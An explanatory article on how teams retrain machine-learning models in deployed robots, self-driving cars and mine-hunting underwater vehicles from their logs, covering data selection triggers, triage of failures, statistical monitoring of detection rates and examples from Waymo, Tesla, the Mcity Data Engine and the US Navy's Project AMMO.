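# Retraining deployed robots and vehicles from their logs, and how people check the new models

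## What a retraining loop is and who takes part in it

A retraining loop is the cycle by which people update the machine-learning models in working robots and vehicles. The machines record sensor data while they work. Engineers and operators then select some of the recordings and decide whether the model needs changing. If it does, they retrain it, test the new version and send it to the machines, which go on recording. The car industry usually calls this a "data flywheel" or "data engine". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the loop as finding a model's wrong predictions in service, relabelling those cases, retraining the model and redeploying it.

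Developers need such a loop because no training set contains every condition a machine will meet. Underwater training sets miss many conditions because collecting sonar data takes specialised equipment and trained operators, and checking and annotating the recordings reduces the usable amount further. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (2020), a study of automatic target recognition (ATR, the detection of objects such as mines in sonar images), attributes the often insufficient performance of detectors at sea to this shortage, which leaves some seabeds almost absent from the training data.

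### The model on board

An onboard model turns sensor readings into information the machine can act on. In a self-driving car, this means perceiving the surroundings, predicting how they will change and choosing a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by the American robotaxi company, describes one way to divide this work. An encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time into objects and their properties. A second model, trained to connect images with language, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder then predicts the movements of other road users and generates the car's own trajectory, which a separate layer checks. A sonar detector only marks places in an image of the seabed, and other software or a person decides what to do about them.

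A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output for a given input. If x is the sensor reading, y the output and θ the parameters, the model is a function y = f(x; θ). Training adjusts θ until the outputs on example data are close to the data's labels. A label is the answer attached to a piece of data, such as "mine", "rock" or "the robot packed the phone correctly".

A frozen model keeps the same θ while the machine operates, whereas a model that learns during operation changes θ as data come in. The 2020 sonar study fine-tuned its detector on the data the vehicle was currently observing, and some robot fleets now also learn while they work. Most of what follows concerns frozen models.

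A frozen model fits the conditions it was trained in. A machine's operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may work by itself. Drift is a change in the world or in the sensors that makes the data differ from what the model was trained on. In an invented example, a naval survey team runs a small underwater vehicle with a side-scan sonar, which sends sound pulses out to both sides and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A detector on board draws a box around anything that resembles a mine and gives it a score. The team's engineers trained version 1 of the detector mostly on flat sand. This season the vehicle works in a bay with rippled sand and weed-covered rocks, and the detector begins to miss mines and draw boxes around stones.

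The imaginary team's difficulty is a real one, and the US Navy's Project AMMO exists to update detectors of this kind. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, report that detector performance falls rapidly on complex seabeds, where strong textures both create false detections and hide real objects. In their partial remedy, which leaves the detector unchanged, software on the vehicle inserts simulated objects into the fresh sonar images, runs the detector on them and maps the areas where it fails. In a simulated mission, the vehicle then went back over those areas at the end of its run. A machine can therefore adapt its behaviour a good deal while θ stays frozen, but the extra pass only runs the same detector over those areas again.

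### The stages

For the sonar team, one turn of the loop has eight stages.

1. Record: echoes, positions and the detector's outputs go in, along with any interventions (moments when a person takes over from, corrects or advises the machine), and a time-stamped log comes out.
2. Select: the whole log goes in, and a much smaller set of moments comes out, chosen by people or by triggers, which are rules for what to save or send for review.
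3. Decide: the selected moments go in, and a verdict comes out, which may be to retrain, to repair a sensor or to do nothing.
4. Label: unlabelled sonar images go in, and images with agreed answers come out.
5. Retrain: the old training data and the new labelled images go in, and a candidate version 2 comes out.
6. Test: version 1, version 2 and data that neither has trained on go in, and a comparison comes out.
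7. Release: the comparison goes to whoever has authority to approve it, and either version 2 goes out to the vehicles or the candidate goes back to the engineers.
8. Watch: reports from the new version's first missions go in, and what comes out is fresh material for the next turn or, if things go badly, an order to return to version 1.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) compresses such a loop into a few operations. In simplified notation, two of its lines read:

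D(k+1) = D(k) ∪ Curate(B(k))

π(k+1) = Accept(π̃, π(k); E)

Here B(k) is the batch of recordings from round k, D(k) the training data gathered so far, π(k) the version in service, π̃ the retrained candidate and E a set of test conditions not used in training. The first line adds new data to the old, so the flat-sand images stay in the training set when images of ripples are added. Under the second, the candidate replaces the version in service only if it does better on E.

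### Where the loop fits into engineering

For decades engineers have used the V-model to develop technical systems. The left arm of the V runs down from requirements through design to the finished component, and the right arm runs back up through tests that check the product against those requirements and that design. This works well for a controller with hand-written rules, but less well for one that learns its behaviour from data.

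Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, join the two ends of the V to form a loop. The left arm starts with the operating domain of the whole machine, narrows it to one function (here, finding mines) and then translates that into a description of the data, including which seabeds, ranges and headings it should cover. They regard this translation as a weak point because application experts and neural network experts use different terms, and requirements get lost between them. Development is at the bottom of the V. The right arm has five evaluations, each closer to real use. The first two use simulated data and recorded real data. The third runs the new model on a working machine without letting it control anything (shadow mode), the fourth takes place at a controlled site such as a proving ground,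 and the fifth takes place in the field. The machine is monitored after release, and if a deficiency is found, work resumes at the top of the left arm.

That return point matters because another training run may not fix the problem. Ullrich and colleagues trace a data-related failure by checking which levels of the specifications already covered the failing case. Suppose version 1 misses a mine among ripples. If the plan for the dataset called for ripples but the dataset contains too few, the team made a mistake in building the dataset. If the description of the data included ripples but the plan left them out, the plan needs correcting. If neither included ripples, the description has to change, and so does every level below it. The model's architecture can also be at fault, in which case more ripple images may not help much.

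The scheme is still an outline. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate it with a rough example from highway driving, leave each developer to make the safety argument, and accept that following the process does not by itself make a system safe.

### Why developers retrain offline

Offline retraining means using recorded data to update a model between periods of operation, on computers other than the machine's own. One reason for doing this is the machine's limited computing power. Waymo, for example, trains "teacher" models that are too big to run on its cars, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, and installs only a student in each car.

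Testing is another reason to update the model between missions. Suppose the sonar team measures a detection rate of 90%, meaning that version 1 finds nine in ten of the real mines in a test set. That rate applies only to the θ that was tested. If the detector then adjusts itself to a week of new seabed, its θ changes, and nobody has measured the detection rate for the new θ. The interval between missions also gives people time to check whether the update has damaged the model. A model trained on new material can lose some of its earlier abilities, which is known as forgetting. Ullrich and colleagues say offline updates reduce this risk because the checks come before deployment.

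Retraining takes time, and until version 2 arrives, every vehicle that carries version 1 will keep missing the same kind of mine in the same kind of ripples. The team can limit the harm by taking rippled seabed out of the operating domain, or by having a person read all the images from such areas. Both measures take time, and both depend on somebody having noticed the problem.

### Three settings

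The length of the delay, and how much of it people can use for checking, depend heavily on the machine. An underwater vehicle communicates through sound, over a link too narrow for its survey data. Macelloni and Jakuba explain in *Machine Learning Co-Exploration* that operators therefore cannot analyse most of the data in real time, and can redirect a survey towards a promising target only after they have downloaded and interpreted the recordings. The shortest possible cycle is therefore one mission, and the battery can set its length. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), a general framework for robots that gather training data while doing useful work, defines each round by limits of this kind. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) points out that a model on an underwater vehicle has to be safe without live supervision. Once the vehicle is back on deck, the crew has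 the complete log and time to read it before the next dive. Macelloni and Jakuba's project aims to loosen the one-mission limit by giving developers some access to the algorithms during a dive, at first with people on the surface approving each change of plan that the software proposes.

A robotaxi fleet has no such pause, because some of its cars are always driving and recording. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars cover millions of miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, even one million miles a week would produce 50,000 hours of recordings, enough to occupy 1,250 full-time viewers. Waymo has software review the driving first. A model called the Critic flags poor driving, and other models label it. The company then retrains the driving model and checks the result in simulation and then against its safety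 framework. Human engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo does not state in either post how long it takes from the first flag until a fix is running in cars on the road.

Waymo wrote these descriptions of its own process. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, read the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo has also had to correct its software through formal safety recalls. The design calls for some caution too, because the Critic that finds a fault also verifies the repair, and the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from the same foundation model. If the foundation model represents a kind of object badly, all three could miss it.

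Robot arms in a workshop can complete the retraining loop much faster. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots shared one model, which computers in the cloud updated while the robots worked. Operators marked each attempt at a task as a success or a failure and reset the scene. On a phone-packaging task, each robot produced a labelled attempt about every four minutes, or one every 2.5 seconds across the fleet. The procedure had no step for approving each intermediate version, and different robots could be running different versions at the same time. The researchers did the full check at the end, giving each resulting model 120 trials on two robots that had taken no part in the training. This may be reasonable for packing phones, where someone can reset the scene after a failed attempt, but on a public road it would mean using each intermediate version in traffic before it had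 been tested.

In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), a single robot arm stopped and held its position whenever a measure of the model's uncertainty triggered a request for help, and a person then supplied the correction. The researchers retrained the model on the original data plus the corrections. The corrections took about two minutes of active human control for each of two pushing tasks.

### The people and their decisions

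Six kinds of people recur in these loops, under varying job titles.

| Person | What they look at | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mission operator | The mission plan, and the recordings after recovery | Where the machine works, and which finds need a second look |
| Remote assistant | A live view from a machine in difficulty | What that machine should do next |
| Triage analyst | A queue of logged events | What caused each event, and how serious it is |
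| Annotator | Single images, sonar strips or task attempts | Which label each one gets |
| Engineer | Groups of failures, training data, test results | Whether to retrain, on what data, and which candidate to put forward |
| Release board | A summary of the evidence | Whether the new version may enter service |

All six can truthfully say that they carry out "human review", but they mean quite different acts. *Full-Scale Continuous Synthetic Sonar Data Generation with Markov Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes post-mission analysis in mine hunting as an operator looking through seabed scans for objects. That operator is checking the seabed, though the same scans can also help someone judge whether the detector needs retraining. A remote assistant who guides a car round a roadworks barrier decides what that car does there, without changing the model.

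Annotators increasingly correct labels produced by other models instead of labeling from scratch. Abbaspour and colleagues treat expert verification as a critical safety check for difficult scenes, such as those with bad weather or several road users hiding one another. The expert confirms that a label is correct, but this doesn't show how a model trained on it will drive.

The release board works furthest from the raw data and depends on what triage analysts, annotators and engineers chose to count. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria and gives a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board roles in the decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the procedure, defines the reviewers' task as assessing how much risk remains in a new deployment. Waymo applies the criteria to "safety-relevant"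 software updates, so somebody must first decide which updates those are.

The sonar team's ship may have no board. The technician who planned the mission could also read the scans, label them, retrain the detector and load version 2 onto the vehicle. This makes retraining quick, but if the technician has mistaken a half-buried mine for a stone, that mistake goes into both the training labels and the test set, and version 2 scores well for repeating it.

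## Which parts of the logs are kept and looked at

People see only a small part of what a working machine records. Full sensor recordings fill disks, take a long time to send and would take too many people to watch. Waymo says the data in its own loop amounts to exabytes (one exabyte is a million terabytes). Tesla's fleet can provide 500 years of driving data every day, according to a summary of a company talk that Merritt (2025) posted online. That figure, about 4.4 million hours, is what the cars could supply, which may be much more than Tesla collects.

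### From 1,000 hours to 160 minutes

If a company runs 100 test cars, each with a safety driver, for ten hours a day at an average of 20 miles an hour, it records 1,000 hours of driving over 20,000 miles each day. If each car records two gigabytes a minute, it ends the day with 1.2 terabytes, which would take almost 27 hours to upload at 100 megabits a second, so the next day's driving would begin before the upload finished. Keeping all the cars' data for a year would take about 44,000 terabytes of storage, and watching each day's recordings in full would take 125 people eight hours.

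The company therefore saves 30-second clips around selected moments. Crowd-sourced data reported by Fortune (2025) gives a rough scale for interventions: in mid-2025, drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance software had a critical disengagement (an urgent takeover) about every 340 miles. Newer software may need fewer takeovers. The other rates below are invented.

| Why the clip was saved | Assumption | Clips a day | Minutes |
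|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | One every 340 miles | 59 | 29.5 |
| Hard braking | One every 200 miles | 100 | 50 |
| Low model confidence | The 100 least certain moments | 100 | 50 |
| Random choice | 60 moments | 60 | 30 |
| Total | | 319 | 159.5 |

Reviewers would see about one minute in every 376. One person could watch the clips in a morning, though judging them would take longer. Nobody would look at the other 59,840 minutes, so the choice of triggers largely determines which faults the company can find.

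### Triggers that respond to events

The simplest triggers respond to something that has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The car saves the seconds before and after the safety driver takes the wheel. It does the same for hard braking, which it detects when a motion sensor reading exceeds a set limit. Some of these clips contain no model fault, because the driver was nervous or another car cut in.

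Both triggers miss errors that have no immediate consequence. If the car fails to detect a cyclist who then turns off the road, nobody intervenes and the car doesn't brake. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and an underwater vehicle has nobody on board to notice when its detector misses a mine.

False braking is easier to find because it leaves a trace in the logs. Cars running an early version of Tesla's software braked for parked vehicles that the software wrongly predicted would pull out. According to Tesla's account in AIwire (2023), the company searched its fleet for similar cases, added 14,000 videos to the training set and retrained the network. The opposite error, failing to predict that a parked car will pull out, leaves a trace only when the two cars come close to each other.

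### Triggers that use the model's outputs

A second group of triggers needs no visible incident. Many models output a probability for each possible answer, and entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1, and its maximum with three possible answers is about 1.58 bits.

Suppose the sonar team's detector gives one patch of seabed a probability of 0.40 for "mine", 0.35 for "rock" and 0.25 for "sand", for an entropy of 1.56 bits. Another patch gets 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, for an entropy of 0.28 bits. If the trigger saves everything above 1 bit, a person will see only the first patch, which may well be a rock. If the second is a mine covered in weed, the trigger has failed to save the more serious error.

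In active learning, the current model's outputs help decide which examples people label next. The model's confidence is an appealing signal because it is available immediately. Abbaspour and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the true error rate, which nobody can calculate until the examples have labels.

Disagreement is another signal that needs no labels. If two models give conflicting answers about the same object, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, if a detector draws a box around a pedestrian in video frames 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not in frame 3, it probably missed her in that frame. Radar works through fog that blocks a camera's view, so a recording is worth saving if the radar picks up an echo from a stretch of road that the camera model reports as empty. But disagreement doesn't reveal every error, because models trained on the same labels tend to fail on the same images, and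 a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame produces no disagreement between frames.

To find unusual inputs, software converts each new image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and measures its distance from the embeddings of the training images. If a detector was trained on flat sand, this would flag images of rippled seabed as unusual. It would also flag images taken with mud on the camera lens, a problem that requires cleaning rather than retraining. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe comparing all the recent embeddings with a reference set, which can reveal gradual drift even when no single image looks unusual.

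Some teams combine such signals. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, summarise the common ideas in one score for the value of a scene s:

V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s | θ) + w_d D(s | D_train)

R measures physical danger, U the uncertainty of the model with parameters θ, and D the distance from the existing training data. The weights w set how much each counts. The score changes as the model improves, because a scene that was difficult for version 1 may be easy for version 2. A team that keeps its old recordings therefore has to score them again after each update. Xu and colleagues favour this over accumulating more ordinary driving, which they expect to bring rapidly diminishing returns.

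### Searching for a named kind of scene

Engineers who know what they need can search the logs for it. Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* (2020) describes an early search tool. Before then, an engineer looking for people on scooters might have searched for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and also gotten many other things that fit that description. The tool stored an embedding for every object in the logs, so an engineer could submit a photograph or drawing of a cactus and get similar objects back in seconds. Engineers could also search by narrow category, such as a breed of dog, or by words visible in the scene, such as "oversized" on the back of a truck.

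A search of this kind only covers recordings that the company has kept. Tesla has patented a method that works forwards, by telling cars what to save from now on. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, uses the example of a network that has difficulty recognising tunnel exits:

1. Engineers collect a small set of images with and without tunnel exits, perhaps a few hundred.
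2. They run these through the network already installed in the cars and take the output of an intermediate layer.
3. They train a small classifier on that output to score how likely an image is to show a tunnel exit.
4. They send the classifier to the cars over a wireless link, without changing the driving software.
5. Each car saves images that score above a threshold, subject to conditions such as no more than one capture every 30 minutes or a recent disengagement.
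6. The car uploads the images with details such as location, speed and time of day, and people review and annotate them for retraining.

The small classifier needs little computing power because it uses features that the main network's intermediate layers have already computed. If those layers barely distinguish a tunnel exit from a bright wall, the classifier will have trouble with the same images. Tesla filed the application in 2019, and the European patent dates from May 2025. The patent doesn't prove that Tesla's cars work this way now.

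Random sampling uses none of these signals. It selects scenes roughly in proportion to how often they occur, so most of the clips show uneventful driving, and finding rare objects takes a lot of clips. But it is the only method here whose results don't depend on somebody's idea of what a failure looks like.

### What the companies disclose

Tesla and Waymo both say they select data automatically, but neither gives the figures outsiders would need to judge how well this works. Tesla claims on its *AI & Robotics* page that its networks learn from complicated and diverse scenarios drawn repeatedly from millions of cars. The talk that Merritt summarised mentions triggers for rare cases such as complex intersections.

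Waymo tunes the Critic, its model for judging driving, to flag dangerous or illegal driving as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It makes smaller student versions of the Critic, as it does with the driving model, and runs them on the logs. It also finds cases through feedback from riders and communities. Waymo doesn't report in either of its posts how much poor driving the Critic misses.

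### A measured example: the Mcity Data Engine

In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source system they built for selecting data and retraining models. They tried it on images from roadside fisheye cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan, aiming to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists.

A user types the names of the objects to look for. Five general-purpose detectors that accept these names as text draw boxes on each image, and the software keeps a box only if at least three detectors agree on it. Discarding images with no such box around a pedestrian or cyclist removed 56.54% of the incoming images. The researchers then kept only images with several people, which raised the discarded share to 99.34%. They labelled 100 of the remaining images by hand and added them to their original training data.

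Bogdoll and colleagues retrained YOLOv11n, a small and fast object detector, and compared it with the model trained on the original data alone. The first version had 17.45% higher mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms across many confidence settings, but its detection rate was 2.45% lower. A second version, saved at a different point in the same training run, had 14.5% higher mean average precision and a 12.79% higher detection rate, but more false alarms. They recommended this second version because missing a pedestrian is worse than an occasional false alarm. A third version had a 26.05% higher detection rate, but so many more false alarms that they advised against it.

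The gains are encouraging for 100 labelled images, though they come from a single round. The researchers chose the model versions by their scores on the same validation images they used to measure the gains, so the reported gains are somewhat overstated. They also didn't train a comparison model on 100 randomly chosen images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from selecting images well and how much came from having more labels.

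The selection step also misses many people. Before choosing the five detectors, Bogdoll and colleagues tested candidates on 1,260 pedestrians and cyclists whose positions they already knew. The best candidate found only 44% of them. In the working system, even if that detector found someone, two others had to detect them too, and the final filter would reject anyone alone in the picture. The procedure would therefore probably discard a lone cyclist who is hard to see, though a street detector needs to learn from such cases.

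### Choosing what to keep when storage is limited

An underwater vehicle may have to decide during the mission which readings to keep. In *Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources*, Tešnar, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) used data from Dagon, a research vehicle driven round a saltwater basin, to compare rules for making this choice. Their model predicted the vehicle's acceleration from its speed and thruster settings. They retrained it whenever a new reading was added to the store, which held 100 readings.

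To estimate uncertainty, they trained ten small networks on the same task and measured the spread of their predictions. They then tested three rules:

- Threshold stores a new reading if its uncertainty is above a fixed limit, and deletes a stored reading at random to make room.
- Greedy stores a new reading if it is more uncertain than the least uncertain one in the store, which it replaces.
- Threshold-Greedy requires a new reading to pass the limit, then deletes the least uncertain stored reading.

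For comparison, they also tried rules that ignored uncertainty. Cumulative error in the table is the prediction error on test data summed over the whole learning process, so poor predictions along the way increase it.

| Rule | Cumulative error | Lowest error reached | Readings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest 100 | 45.87 | 0.0036 | All |
| Add every reading, delete at random | 32.44 | 0.0029 | All |
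| Add at random, delete at random | 28.61 | 0.0012 | 20.5% |
| Greedy | 23.01 | 0.0016 | 97.4% |
| Threshold | 21.50 | 0.0013 | 28.5% |
| Threshold-Greedy | 24.93 | 0.0023 | 9.3% |

Threshold selection had the lowest cumulative error and was the steadiest late on. Greedy selection learned fastest at first but accepted almost every reading, probably because the model's uncertainty about the data it has stored soon drops. Random selection got sharply worse halfway through but had the lowest final error, which was still about five times that of a model trained offline on all the data.

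The advantage of the uncertainty rules also depended on how the researchers measured uncertainty, and the best estimate required training ten networks. When they replaced the ten networks with dropout, which runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off, random selection had a lower cumulative error than all three uncertainty rules. With Flipout, another method that takes less compute, the three rules did even worse against the simpler ones.

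Tešnar and colleagues had to tune the threshold beforehand, which they acknowledge may be impractical at sea. They also took their test readings at regular intervals from the same recording as the training readings, so the test covered familiar manoeuvres in the same basin. They have not yet tested the rules on a vehicle in operation.

### The confident miss

All the triggers based on the model's outputs can miss mistakes the model makes confidently, and better tuning can't fix this. Suppose the sonar team's vehicle passes a half-buried mine on flat sand, and the detector gives it a 2% probability of being a mine, so the entropy is low. Other detectors trained on the same images also classify it as sand, and the result stays the same over the next few lines of sonar data. Flat sand is familiar, so the image doesn't count as unusual. In the formula from Xu and colleagues, uncertainty and rarity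 are both low, and the vehicle is in no physical danger that would raise the risk term. The team doesn't search the logs for half-buried mines either, because it doesn't know the detector has trouble with them.

The resulting selection bias also distorts the team's measurements. Suppose the vehicle passes 100 mines. Version 1 reports 80, gives 12 a score too low for a report but high enough to trigger a review, and gives the other 8, which are half buried, a score too low for either. After the review, the team knows of 92 mines and calculates a detection rate of 80/92, or 87%, but the true rate is 80%. The team retrains, and version 2 finds all 92 but still misses the 8 half-buried mines, none of which are in the new data. Its measured detection rate is 100%, while the true rate is 92%.

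A coverage check helps only with gaps that somebody has thought of. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset without night scenes for a car that is meant to drive at night. A team can find that gap by comparing the data with the operating domain, but it won't notice that the data has no "half-buried" examples unless that category is on its list.

Retraining loops that begin with known failures also miss failures that nobody has observed. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a training framework from the car maker Xiaomi EV, uses observed driving failures and errors in the model's reasoning to decide which cases people annotate next. This makes efficient use of annotators' time.

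### Partial remedies

Random audits can find confident misses, provided the reviewer searches the whole image, including the areas where the model drew nothing. They are slow to find rare ones. If a failure appears in a fraction f of all clips, the chance that n random clips contain at least one example is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The imaginary car company reviews 60 random clips a day. If a failure appears in one clip out of 10,000, the chance that a day's sample includes it is about 0.6%. After 250 days and 15,000 clips, the chance of having sampled it at least once is 78%. The fleet produces the equivalent of 120,000 clips a day, so by then the failure would have occurred about 3,000 times. A reviewer can also see an example and fail to recognise it. Auditing more clips from difficult conditions, such as rain or rippled seabed, raises the chance of finding the failure if it is more common in those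 conditions.

Reports from outsiders don't depend on the model's confidence. A passenger, a resident or a police officer can report something that every trigger missed, as happened when people outside Waymo reported its cars' school-bus violations. These reports mostly cover errors that bystanders can see and have a reason to complain about, so they are of little use for a detector surveying an empty bay.

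A machine's later recordings sometimes show what it missed earlier. If a car travelling at 30 miles an hour first detects a stationary pedestrian at 25 metres, software can trace her position back through the recording and find her in images from four seconds earlier, when the car was nearly 80 metres away. Those images become examples of a miss, already labelled with her correct position. This only works if the car holds the last several seconds of all its recordings in temporary storage until its software determines whether to save them.

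The sonar team can do something similar by surveying the same ground from two directions. A half-buried mine may cast a clear acoustic shadow on one heading and almost none on the other. If the detector finds it only on the second pass, the team can go back and label it in the first recording. The team can also check the detector with simulated targets, like those Guerneve and colleagues insert into sonar images, because the team knows where each one is. However, these targets only represent the kinds of mine that someone chose to simulate. If the detector misses a real mine on every heading, no trigger is set off, and the team will learn of the mine only if a person reads those images or a diver finds it.

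## How people decide whether the model needs an update

People first sort logged events by cause and seriousness, a step called triage. Retraining changes only the model's parameters, and many failures that look like model errors have other causes.

### One missed dummy

Suppose the sonar team lays 20 dummy mines at recorded positions to check the detector on every mission. After one mission, the log contains no report near dummy 7. The triage analyst starts with the explanations that are quickest to rule out.

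She reads the mission settings and the list of dummies, because an operator may have chosen the wrong sonar range, or a diver may have lifted dummy 7 the day before. Then she checks the positions. A vehicle can't receive GPS signals under water, so its position estimate gets worse until it surfaces. If the detector reported an object 30 metres from where dummy 7 should be, the scoring software may have counted a correct detection as one miss and one false alarm. She also looks at other images from the same side of the vehicle, since a failing transducer would weaken all of them. Finally, she checks whether the planned route put dummy 7 in the gap that a side-scan sonar leaves directly beneath the vehicle.

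If all this looks normal, she runs version 1 ashore on the recorded echoes, a simple form of log replay. If version 1 gives a clear image of dummy 7 a low score, the model is probably at fault. A high score means the model works and other software on the vehicle lost or spoiled the result.

| Cause | What the analyst finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Wrong sonar range, or an outdated list of dummies | Correct the setting or the list |
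| Map error | A report 30 metres from the recorded position | Correct the position |
| Sensor fault | Weak echoes all along one side | Replace the part |
| Planning rule | Dummy 7 in the gap under the vehicle | Change the spacing of the survey lines |
| Model error | A clear image with a low score | Consider retraining |

A wrong diagnosis can make the detector worse. If the analyst overlooks the position error, an annotator may draw a box marked "mine" around bare sand 30 metres from the real dummy, and version 2 will train on it. Retraining on images from the weak transducer might teach the model to compensate for the fault, and that compensation would cause errors once somebody replaces the part.

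A car that stops for a traffic light the city has removed may need a new map rather than a retrained model, and one that detects a cyclist but passes too close may need a different planning rule. Planning faults are harder to separate from model errors when a learned model also plans the route, as in Waymo's cars.

### Alternatives to retraining

Even a confirmed model error may not justify an update. A detector with a 90% detection rate misses one mine in ten when nothing has changed, and dummy 7 may be one of those misses. The team can then reasonably leave the model unchanged, provided they keep the recording so they can recognize a second miss of the same kind.

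If the misses cluster on rippled seabed, the team can exclude those areas from the operating domain and search them by other means. A hand-written rule may be less drastic. For example, the team could lower the score at which the detector reports an object from 0.5 to 0.3, over ripples only. If this recovers three of five missed dummies but raises false reports from 10 to 40 per square kilometre, it may be acceptable for a week but not for a season. Rules also accumulate, and each new one can interfere with the others.

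Rollback, which returns machines to an earlier version, makes sense when the problem began with a release and the earlier version handled the same cases well. It would not help the sonar team, whose problem began when the vehicle moved to a new bay. Correcting a map usually takes less work than the other options, but it fixes only one place.

Retraining is the slowest remedy and may weaken abilities the model already has. It is a good choice when the error keeps recurring in conditions where the machine has to work, the sensor recorded the object clearly, and people can agree on what the object was. If analysts can't tell a weed-covered mine from a rock in the sonar image, training on their guesses is unlikely to help, but a second pass from another direction might help. The team can also combine remedies. For example, it could avoid the ripples this week while it prepares version 2.

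### Fifteen out of twenty

Version 1 should find about 18 of the 20 dummies on an average mission. One day it finds 15. If each dummy has the same 90% chance of detection and the results are independent, the probability of exactly k finds is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k dummies out of 20. Adding up the values for k from 0 to 15 gives 4.3%. That looks like strong evidence of a change, but the team flies many missions. Over 20 of them, the probability that an unchanged detector scores 15 or lower at least once is

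1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁰ ≈ 59%

An alarm set at 15 would therefore go off in most seasons even if the detector hadn't changed. Setting it lower reduces false alarms but also makes people less likely to notice a real decline.

| Alarm if the detector finds | False alarm on one mission | At least one false alarm in 20 missions | Alarm on one mission if the rate has fallen to 80% | If it has fallen to 70% |
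|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 4.3% | 59% | 37% | 76% |
| 14 or fewer | 1.1% | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| 13 or fewer | 0.2% | 5% | 9% | 39% |

With only 20 dummies, no threshold does well in every column. A sensible policy is to respond to a score of 15 with a low-effort check, such as triaging the five misses or repeating the mission, and to require more evidence before retraining.

The probability that nothing has changed also depends on how likely a change was beforehand, so it is not the 4.3%, though the two are easy to confuse. If the team thought there was a 10% chance that the rate had dropped to 70%, and otherwise expected 90%, a score of exactly 15 raises the chance of a drop to about 38%, which still leaves the detector more likely to be unchanged.

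The starting figure of 90% is uncertain too. If it came from a test in which the detector found 180 of 200 targets, the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 93%. A detector whose rate had been 86% all along would find 15 or fewer targets on roughly one mission in seven.

The team may learn more from where the five misses occurred than from how many there were. Suppose 8 of the 20 dummies lay on ripples and all five misses were among those 8. If terrain made no difference, that would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. This is a good reason to suspect ripples, but a weaker one if the analyst tried depth, range and heading before terrain, because when someone tries several groupings, one will often look striking by chance.

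### Tracking the rate over several missions

A threshold for single missions discards everything the team learned on earlier ones. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. For a team that wants to notice a fall from 90% to 80%, it amounts to

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + m(t) − 2.9)

Here m(t) is the number of dummies missed on mission t. A detector that finds 90% of the dummies misses two per mission on average, and one that finds 80% misses four, so S tends to stay near zero in the first case and climb in the second. The value 2.9 comes from comparing the probability of each result under the two rates. The team raises an alarm when S reaches 5.

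| Mission | Dummies missed | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

Only mission 3 would have set off a single-mission alarm at 15. The chart's alarm goes off on mission 6, after a run of mediocre results. If mission 3 had been bad luck, and one and two dummies had been missed on the next two missions, S would have dropped back to zero. With these settings, false alarms occur less than once in 50 missions on average, and the chart takes about five missions to detect a fall to 80%.

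The chart shows the detection rate for dummy mines, which is useful only if the dummies resemble real mines and the team lays them on the kinds of seabed it searches. Many fleets have no known targets. They can instead check whether their inputs have changed by comparing the embeddings of new images with those of the training images, but a change in the inputs may not affect the detector's performance.

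### Project AMMO

*DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025) gives the official account of why the US Navy started this project. At the time, Beck headed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and Plumb was the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The Navy had found that a set of mine-hunting vehicles produced false detections after moving to a new place. Updating the model involved flying hard drives around and took six months.

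DIU invited companies to propose tools in May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the firms it chose. Domino Data Lab (2024), another of those firms, quoted Beck as saying that 30 proposals came in. Five companies received prototype agreements that autumn: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that their contracts were worth up to $7.5 million in total. The companies supplied software for tracking, changing and redeploying models. The detectors come from developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DIU information reported by ExecutiveBiz. Navy slides by Chen (2025) give the MK 18 family of underwater vehicles as the project's example use.

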